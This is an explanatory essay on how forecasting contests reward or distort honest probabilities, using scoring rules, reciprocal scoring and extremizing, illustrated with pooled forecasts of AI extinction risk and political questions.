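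### When only the winner gets a prize

Proper scoring rules are designed for forecasters who care about their expected score, but in most contests forecasters care about beating other people. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who want both a good score and to beat a rival, and showed that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the ones they believe.

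Suppose your credence in an event is 2% and you expect your only rival in a forecasting contest to say 1%. If you answer honestly, you win only if the event happens, which you think has a 2% chance. If you say 0%, you win if it doesn't happen, so your chance of winning rises to 98%. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a forecaster who believes 80% and faces a rival at 90% should answer above 90%.

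Your rival can reason in the same way, and 0% is the only answer that nobody can undercut. Switching to the log score doesn't help in a one-question contest, because losing by an infinite margin is no worse than losing by a small one.

Adding questions to a forecasting contest makes it more attractive to report honest probabilities. Suppose a contest has 50 independent questions, each about an event with a 2% chance, and the best Brier score wins. Someone who always answers 0% beats someone who always answers 2% only if none of the events happens, which has a 36% chance. But if hundreds of people are competing for one prize, a 36% chance of beating all the honest forecasters may still be a good gamble.

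Some competitors think this way. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, runs one on the results of an American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won it in 2017, said he had modelled what his competitors would submit as well as who would win each game. He then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that exaggeration can also make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident, so the track record of very confident forecasts is harder to interpret. The Good Judgment Project gave its top 2% of forecasters the title of superforecaster and paid for them to travel to a conference, so some of the 16% of completely certain forecasts that proved wrong may have been gambles to win these rewards. But the forecasters were well calibrated on average, which suggests that most weren't gambling most of the time.

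Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance of the prize. With two forecasters, your chance of winning could be

½ × (1 + your rival's Brier score − your Brier score).

In the example with credences of 2% and 1%, your expected chance of winning the lottery is 50.005% if you answer honestly and 49.985% if you answer 0%, a difference of only 0.02 percentage points. The lottery can't use the log score to increase that difference, because an infinite penalty would make somebody's chance of winning negative. For many independent questions, the researchers propose running one lottery per question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance that this picks the best forecaster approaches 100% as the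 number of questions grows.

Metaculus divides prize money among many forecasters in proportion to the square of each person's total score relative to other forecasters, and people with negative totals get nothing. Metaculus calls this method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. Questions about AI progress are often closely related, so an AI tournament may have fewer independent questions than it appears to.

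In one model that Witkowski and colleagues discuss, exaggeration makes a plain average of forecasts more accurate, because it offsets the average's tendency to stay too close to the middle. But in a log-odds pool, a single exaggerated forecast of 0% makes the combined forecast 0%, as long as nobody else answers 100%.

### Nobody collects after extinction

An online discussion called *some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking comment about Metaculus's question on human extinction by 2100. The commenter recommends giving the lowest probability allowed, because you get the most points if humanity survives and nobody will care about your score if it doesn't.

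The Brier and log scores stop being proper when one of the outcomes can't be scored, as with human extinction. If your credence in extinction is p and you report q, you receive a Brier score of q² if humanity survives and no score if it doesn't. Your expected penalty is (1 − p) × q², which is smallest when q is 0, whatever your credence. Reporting 0 also minimizes your expected penalty under the log score, because the infinite penalty for being wrong applies only if humanity goes extinct, when no one is left to score the forecast.

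The incentive to lie is weak, though. Someone who honestly answers 3% instead of 0% loses only 0.0009 Brier points or 0.03 log points, and not until 2100. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a $100 prize paid in 2100 is worth less than $3 in 2026. A bigger problem is that the score gives people almost no reason to think hard before answering 0%.

People would be alive to score a forecast of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, or of transformative AI arriving by 2060. But the forecasters would wait decades for the result, and many would die before it came.

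### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two teams, asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast, and gives larger prizes for closer predictions. If you believe the other team is careful and accurate, and have no reason to think they see the question differently, your best guess about their answer is your own best guess about the truth.

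The method can also reward carelessness. In the researchers' example, three forecasters win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could agree on zero without doing any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. Agreement on zero is stable because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the work, and they all expect careful research to lead to the same number, only 500 million remains stable.

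In June 2021, the researchers tested the method by asking 1,284 people to forecast the values of ten quantities on 30 June, including oil prices, COVID-19 cases and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned people to three groups. People in the first group could win $100 for accuracy, those in the second could win $100 for matching a panel of superforecasters, and those in the control group entered a lottery unaffected by their forecasts.

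The errors below are medians on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

| Basis of the prize | Error of the central estimate | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Chance | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On central estimates, reciprocal scoring did about as well as rewarding accuracy directly, and clearly better than the lottery. It did slightly worse across the five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

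That second result may not be a real weakness. The measure adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome, so it favours narrow ranges even when a wide range better reflects the forecaster's uncertainty. The typical range between the 5th and 95th percentiles was wider under reciprocal scoring on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two. People trying to match superforecasters seem to have been less certain, and the measure may have penalised them for it. None of the questions asked for the probability of a rare event, so the experiment can't show whether reciprocal scoring reduces answers of 0%.

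In an earlier study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters ranked 13 COVID-19 policies by how many American lives they would save that year. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings were similar (a correlation of 0.83). But agreement didn't guarantee accuracy. The forecasters' median estimate for American COVID-19 deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and they gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September 2021.

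### Honest outliers and careless zeros

Reciprocal scoring would probably suppress some honest outliers. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated the average difference at about 15%. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

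In the researchers' model, a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize reports a weighted average of their own estimate and what they expect others to say. Suppose someone forecasting AI risk weights the two equally and expects the other team's median to be 3%. They would report 11.5% if they believed 20%, and 1.5% if they believed 0%. The 1.5% would be the same whether they had thought carefully about the 0% or not at all.

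The researchers argue that it makes sense to use private information, such as an article in a language few forecasters read. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But this doesn't help someone whose disagreement comes from judgment, because the other team may have read the same argument about AI and found it unconvincing. In Ord's card game, Alice holds the King and so knows that Carol can't win, but Alice would earn more by predicting the 50% that Bob will write.

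Reciprocal scoring also does little to deter careless answers of 0% if the prize depends on squared distance. When the other team's median is 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure for AI extinction by 2100, an answer of 0% has a squared error of only 0.000014. The organiser could instead measure distance in log odds, which would give 0% an infinite penalty. A sincere sceptic could still answer honestly under that rule, because they can predict that other people will say 0.38% without believing it themselves.

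It is probably best to ask people for both their own forecast and a prediction of other people's. Karger and colleagues suggest pairing each long-run question with one about the other team's forecast. Someone can then report a 20% chance of extinction and predict a median of 0.38%, which shows researchers that the person knows they are an outlier. The prize for predicting other people's answers gives no direct reason to take care over the 20%, but it rewards learning why others disagree. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded such predictions, and its forecasts of AI extinction still ranged from 0% to about 92%, so these rewards don't make everyone conform.

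### Each scoring rule has its own pool

A general theorem supports Neyman's advice to choose the scoring rule and the pooling method together. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden proved that each proper scoring rule has a matching pooling method. They imagine a forecaster who pays several experts by the rule and is paid by the same rule for a combined forecast. The matching method gives the forecaster the largest guaranteed profit.

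The pool works by averaging what each expert has at stake, meaning how much better they score if the event happens than if it doesn't. For a forecast of q, the stakes are

Brier score: q² − (1 − q)² = 2q − 1,

log score: ln q − ln(1 − q) = the log odds of q.

The Brier stake of a forecast q is 2q − 1, so averaging stakes is the same as averaging probabilities and gives the linear pool. The log stake is the log-odds of q, so averaging stakes gives the log-odds pool. For forecasts of 10% and 50%, the Brier stakes are −0.8 and 0, which average to −0.4, the stake of a 30% forecast. The log stakes are −2.2 and 0, which average to −1.1, the stake of a 25% forecast.

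The 30% forecast's Brier score is better than a randomly chosen expert's by 0.04 on average, whether the event happens (0.49 against 0.53) or not (0.09 against 0.13).

The stakes also explain why answers of 0% affect the pools so differently. An expert who answers 0% has a stake of −1 under the Brier score, close to the −0.98 for an answer of 1%, but a stake of minus infinity under the log score.

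Rewarding forecasters with the Brier score and then pooling their log odds is risky, because the Brier score gives them almost no reason to distinguish 0% from 1%, and the pool depends heavily on that distinction. An organiser who plans to pool log odds should use the log score instead, or at least ask forecasters to check any answer near 0% or 100%.

### Learning whom to trust

A researcher with a long series of questions could also learn which experts deserve more weight. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, also by Neyman and Roughgarden, studies how to do this when forecasts are pooled in log odds and scored with the log score. The aim is to score almost as well as someone who knew the best fixed weights from the start.

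Without further assumptions, one confident mistake can make it impossible for a pooled forecast to keep up with its best expert. Suppose two experts answer 100 questions, and their forecasts are combined in a logarithmic pool with equal weights and scored with the logarithmic rule. On the first question, one expert gives a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ (about one in 10⁴³), the other says 50%, and the event happens. The pool gives about e⁻⁵⁰ and gets a penalty of 50, while the expert who said 50% gets only 0.69. If that expert then gets every other question exactly right, the pool can never catch up. If the other expert had said exactly 0%, the pool's penalty would be infinite after one question.

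Neyman and Roughgarden solve the problem by assuming that the experts are calibrated, so events that an expert calls one in a million happen one time in a million. Enormous losses are still possible, but they are rare enough to limit the expected loss. The method starts with equal weights and shifts them slightly after each outcome towards weights that would have scored better. It takes smaller steps if any expert's weight becomes very low. The expected gap between its total score and that of the best fixed weights grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so the gap per question shrinks towards zero.

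The result still holds if the experts are only approximately calibrated, as long as none of them understates a probability by more than some fixed factor, such as 10. An expert who says 0.1% when the right figure is 1% meets that condition, but one who says 0% doesn't, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

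## Whether extremizing helps when some answers are already extreme

After combining a group's forecasts, many forecasting teams *extremize* the result, which means moving it further from 50%. For example, 70% might become 78%, and 30% might become 22%. Extremizing has improved forecasts of political events, but it usually lowers estimates of AI risk a great deal and makes the choice of floor matter more.

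The usual method multiplies the pooled log odds by a factor a, which is greater than 1. If the pooled probability is p, the extremized forecast is

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

Extremizing doesn't change a forecast of 50%, because the log odds of 50% are 0. It doesn't change forecasts of 0% or 100% either, so it can't correct a log-odds pool that a single answer of 0% has already reduced to 0%.

### Why averages end up too close to the middle

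The psychologist Jonathan Baron and colleagues give two explanations in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). One is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near the ends of the scale don't cancel when forecasts are averaged. Suppose the best estimate of a risk is 1%, but one forecaster overstates the odds tenfold and another understates them tenfold. They answer 9.2% and 0.1%, which average to 4.6%. This problem doesn't affect the median of a large group, or arguably the log-odds pool, which is 1% in this example.

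People who already pool log odds therefore can't use this reason to extremize. It may even count against them when someone answers 0%, because a mistaken zero is an infinite error on the log-odds scale, and no finite error in the other direction can offset it.

The other explanation applies to all three pools. Each forecaster has only part of the evidence, and sensible people stay closer to the middle to allow for what they don't know. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a different toss, and both tosses land heads. Each expert correctly gives the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads, but the two tosses combined support three quarters. Moving the pool from two thirds to three quarters takes an extremizing factor of about 1.58. If both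 experts had seen the same toss, two thirds would be right and the best factor would be 1.

The best extremizing factor therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Respondents to AI risk surveys probably share a lot of it, which is a reason to extremize their forecasts less.

Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, add that people who know nothing about a question should answer about 50%, which pulls the average towards the middle. This makes sense for a close election, but someone who has never thought about AI causing human extinction might well answer 0% or 1%. Uninformed answers would then pull the average down, and extremizing would push it down further.

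### Results from political forecasting

Ungar and colleagues compared ways of combining forecasts from more than 2,000 people on questions about international politics. Extremizing the average helped more than giving more weight to people with better test scores or less weight to old forecasts. They used a factor of 3 to 4, which would lower the linear pool of the running example (0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%) from 17.2% to between 0.2% and 0.9%. They didn't think this factor would be best for every problem, and they noted that if everyone gives the same forecast, there may be no reason to extremize.

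*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. Its method multiplies the average log odds by a single factor, and it beat several widely used alternatives. The factor with the best Brier score was between 1.161 and 3.921. Across that range, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes anything from 73% to 97%, and a pooled forecast of 5% becomes anything from 3.2% to about one in 100,000.

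In their larger study, of 166 questions, Satopää and colleagues replaced 0% and 100% with 1% and 99% and sorted forecasters into five groups by self-rated expertise. All five were underconfident as groups, and the least expert were generally the most underconfident. Using different replacements slightly changed how underconfident the groups appeared, but not the overall finding. Some change would be expected, because a lower floor already makes a log-odds pool more extreme when most of the extreme answers are right. Less extremizing is then needed afterwards. A researcher who borrows an extremizing factor from another study should therefore check which floor that study used.

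A group's average forecast can be underconfident, meaning too close to 50%, even when its members are overconfident. In the Good Judgment data, forecasters who were completely certain were wrong far too often.

Satopää and colleagues also tested their correction by dividing the 166 questions into ten sets and scoring the model on each set after fitting it to the other nine. The average Brier score was 0.082, compared with 0.089 for a similar model with no correction for underconfidence. This is good evidence that extremizing can help with future political questions, provided the extremizing factor comes from similar questions. A more flexible version, which estimated the correction and the group's forecasts together, became overconfident on questions it hadn't been fitted to.

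### Where the factor of 1.73 comes from

Neyman and Roughgarden looked for an extremizing factor that would be safe even if nobody knew how much the forecasters' evidence overlapped. They considered the worst case, in which the evidence makes the combined estimate as bad as possible, subject to a condition called *projective substitutes*. This condition roughly means that each further forecast adds less when more is already known.

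A method for combining forecasts can be scored from 0, if it is no more accurate than the *prior* (the estimate someone would make before seeing any evidence), to 1, if it is as accurate as a person who has everyone's evidence. With five experts, a plain average guarantees a score of at least 0.34. Multiplying the average's distance from the prior by 1.53 raises the guarantee to 0.41, which is more than any method that ignores the prior can guarantee. As the number of experts grows, the recommended factor approaches √3, or about 1.73.

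This extremizing factor is a compromise. In one example, the experts' evidence is completely independent and the best factor equals the number of experts, so 100 experts would need a factor of 100. If all the experts have the same evidence, the best factor is 1.

The theorem is about estimates of quantities such as GDP growth, and it measures error on the ordinary scale. Applying it directly to probabilities can give impossible results. If the prior is 50%, the linear pool of the five answers is 32.8 percentage points below it, and multiplying that distance by 1.53 gives a probability slightly below zero.

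Jaime Sevilla avoided this by applying the factor to log odds, and acknowledged that doing so went beyond what the theorem proves. Eric Neyman also had doubts about the extension, and thought the factor should ultimately come from data. *Extremizing with the logistic model* gives a simple model in which the extension would be right. If each forecaster's log odds are on average a fraction λ of what all the evidence supports, the correct factor is 1/λ. A factor of 1.73 therefore assumes that λ is about 58%. That seems plausible for a political question, but nobody knows the fraction for AI extinction.

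The assumption of diminishing returns can also fail, as in Ord's card game, where the two cards are far more informative together than either is alone.

### The argument over hindsight

Sevilla first suggested a factor of 2.5 as a rule of thumb. Simon M tried it on about 850 Metaculus questions. With recent forecasts weighted more, the log score worsened from 0.370 to 0.386. The Brier score improved very slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115. The two scores can disagree because the log score penalizes confident mistakes much more. If a pool gives 5% to something that happens, extremizing by a factor of 2.5 raises the log penalty from 3.0 to 7.4, but the Brier penalty only from 0.90 to 1.00.

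Sevilla then tried a factor of 1.5, which did slightly better than no extremizing. Simon M wasn't convinced, because unless a group is perfectly calibrated, some factor will always improve its past scores, and the same factor may not improve its future ones. Metaculus measured its forecasters as 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% since. A factor that corrected the old forecasts could make the new ones overconfident.

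Sevilla suggested choosing the extremizing factor that worked best on the last 100 questions, and was about 70% confident that this would beat the plain log-odds pool on the next 100. Simon M tested the method on past questions and found that the extremized pool did only marginally better than the plain one over roughly the last 200.

Sevilla's later test used 899 Metaculus questions. The scores below give recent forecasts more weight, and lower is better.

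| Method | Log score |
|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.392 |
| Linear pool, factor of 1.60 | 0.355 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.370 |
| Log-odds pool, factor of 1.55 | 0.350 |
| Log-odds pool, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.351 |
| The same, moved away from 36% instead of 50% | 0.340 |

Sevilla chose the factors of 1.55 and 1.60 because they fitted these questions best, so their scores overstate how well they would do on new questions. The factor from the theorem did almost as well without any fitting, which is the best reply to the objection that extremizing only helped because the factors were chosen in hindsight. Extremizing also shrank the gap between the linear pool and the log-odds pool from 0.022 to 0.005, so much of the log-odds pool's original advantage may have come from being more extreme.

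Simon M also thought extremizing made less sense when forecasters could see each other's forecasts, because they would already share some information. This would apply to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants spent months discussing AI risk in teams. But discussion doesn't always remove the benefit of extremizing. Ungar and colleagues got their best results by extremizing the forecasts of teams whose members explained their reasoning to each other.

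Sevilla adapted Simon M's script, which limits forecasts to between 1% and 99%, so neither test can show what extremizing does to a pool that contains forecasts of exactly 0%.

### A larger factor makes the floor matter more

Extremizing multiplies the average log odds by a factor a, which also magnifies the effect of the number a researcher substitutes for 0%. If a share z of people answered 0%, dividing that number by ten multiplies the pooled odds by 10^(−z) without extremizing and by 10^(−az) with it.

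| Floor | Log-odds pool of the five answers | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.14% |
| 0.1% | 4.4% | 1.0% | 0.045% |
| 0.01% | 2.8% | 0.49% | 0.014% |
| One in a million | 1.1% | 0.12% | 0.0014% |

Lowering the floor from 1% to one in a million divides the result by 6 without extremizing, by about 16 with an extremizing factor of 1.5, and by 100 with a factor of 2.5.

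The effect is smaller in groups with few zeros. For the tournament's AI extinction question, where 4.3% of answers were zero, lowering the floor from one in a thousand to one in a trillion would divide the pooled odds by 2.4 without extremizing, by 4.7 with an extremizing factor of 1.73, and by 9.3 with a factor of 2.5. Without extremizing, a tenfold cut in the floor changes the pooled odds by 10% when 4.6% of answers are zero. With a factor of 1.73, that threshold falls to 2.6%, which the AI extinction question exceeds.

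The extremizing factor can matter more than the floor. Grilo's log-odds pool of the tournament's non-zero answers gave a 0.43% chance of AI extinction by 2100. A factor of 1.5 would lower it to 0.03%, and a factor of 2.5 to about one in 800,000.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether to extremize individual answers or only the pooled forecast. Ungar and colleagues found that transforming individual answers first worked poorly, partly because answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log odds. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner and colleagues (2014) got the opposite result. The best of their simpler models corrected each person's forecasts and then averaged the log odds. Its Brier score was 26.7% better than a simple average's, and it did better on 86% of the questions.

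If everyone gets the same factor and the researcher averages log odds, extremizing before or after averaging gives the same result, because multiplying each number by 2.5 also multiplies their average by 2.5. With a floor, the order can matter. Suppose a researcher raises the 0% in the running example to 1%, averages the log odds and then applies a factor of 2.5. The result is 0.14%. If the researcher instead extremizes each answer, raises everything below 1% to 1% and then averages, the result is 3.7%, because the people who said 0%, 1% and 5% all end up at 1%. A paper that reported only "a floor of 1% and a factor of 2.5" could be describing either procedure.

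Someone who wants to extremize without choosing a floor can start from the linear pool or the median. Extremizing by a factor of 2.5 lowers the linear pool of the five answers from 17.2% to 1.9%, and the median from 5% to 0.06%. The results differ 30-fold, but using the same factor for both is a little unfair, since Baron and colleagues found that the mean and the median need different amounts of extremizing.

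### Which direction is outward?

Extremizing moves a pooled forecast away from 50%, so it always lowers a forecast that starts below 50%. On a varied set of political questions, it raises some forecasts and lowers others. Most groups put the risk of an AI catastrophe below 50%, so extremizing lowers the risk they report. It also increases the ratio between their forecasts. Extremizing by a factor of 1.73 would lower the tournament's median forecast of AI extinction from 0.38% to 0.0065% for superforecasters and from 3% to 0.24% for experts. The experts' median would then be 37 times the superforecasters', up from eight times.

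There is nothing special about 50%, however. If the reason for extremizing is that each forecaster has moved only part of the way from a shared starting point, the pool should move further from *that* point. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue for moving averages away from the prior, and *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, a later paper, likewise calls this a more precise description of extremizing than moving towards the nearest extreme. If B is the log odds of the starting point and L is the pooled log odds, the extremized log odds are

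B + a × (L − B).

In Ord's card game, Carol has a one-in-three chance of winning before anyone looks at a card. Alice and Bob both write 50%, and extremizing away from 50% leaves that answer unchanged, whatever the factor. Extremizing away from one third instead, with Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for two experts, gives 55%, which is still far from the correct 100% but closer to it.

About 36% of the Metaculus questions had resolved "yes", and using that figure as the starting point gave the best score in Sevilla's test. Sevilla knew the figure only in hindsight, but it seemed fairly stable over time. AI catastrophes have no such base rate. The table shows how much the choice of starting point would matter for the five answers, with the 0% raised to 1%.

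| Starting point | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9% | 0.14% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 16% | 58% |

The same five people's answers could therefore yield 0.14% or 58%, depending on the starting probability. Someone who starts from 1% would infer from a pooled forecast of 6.8% that the forecasters have found evidence of danger, while someone who starts from 50% would infer that they have found evidence of safety.

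A reader of Sevilla's proposal suggested getting a starting point from well-calibrated people who know little about the subject and haven't researched it. This might work for ordinary questions, but when the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about AI extinction, their median answer was 2% on one form and one in 30 million on another. With a factor of 1.5, extremizing from the first starting point would raise the 6.8% to 12%, and from the second to 99%.

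Even with 50% as the starting point, the result depends on how the researcher divides up the question. In Bates's survey, the average answer for each of the six steps to catastrophe was above 50%, but the product of those averages was 18.7%. Extremizing every step by a factor of 1.5 raises the product to 29%, while extremizing the product itself by the same factor lowers it to 10%.

### Nothing to fit the factor to

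On political questions, a researcher can settle these choices by testing what would have worked on earlier questions. There are no earlier AI catastrophes to test against, and a long run of years without one wouldn't help much. When forecasts are below 50% and the event never happens, a larger extremizing factor always improves the score, whether or not the original forecasts were too high.

Resolved questions about AI progress are the closest substitute, and extremizing would not have helped on them. On the tournament's four questions about AI test results, both superforecasters and experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability below 50%, so moving those averages further from 50% would have made them all less accurate. A factor of 2.5 would have lowered the superforecasters' 2.3% for gold at the Mathematical Olympiad to about one in 12,000. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*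 (2017) analyses when it is better to *anti-extremize*, or move an average towards the middle. Doing so would have helped on these four questions, but four closely related surprises are too few to choose a factor from.
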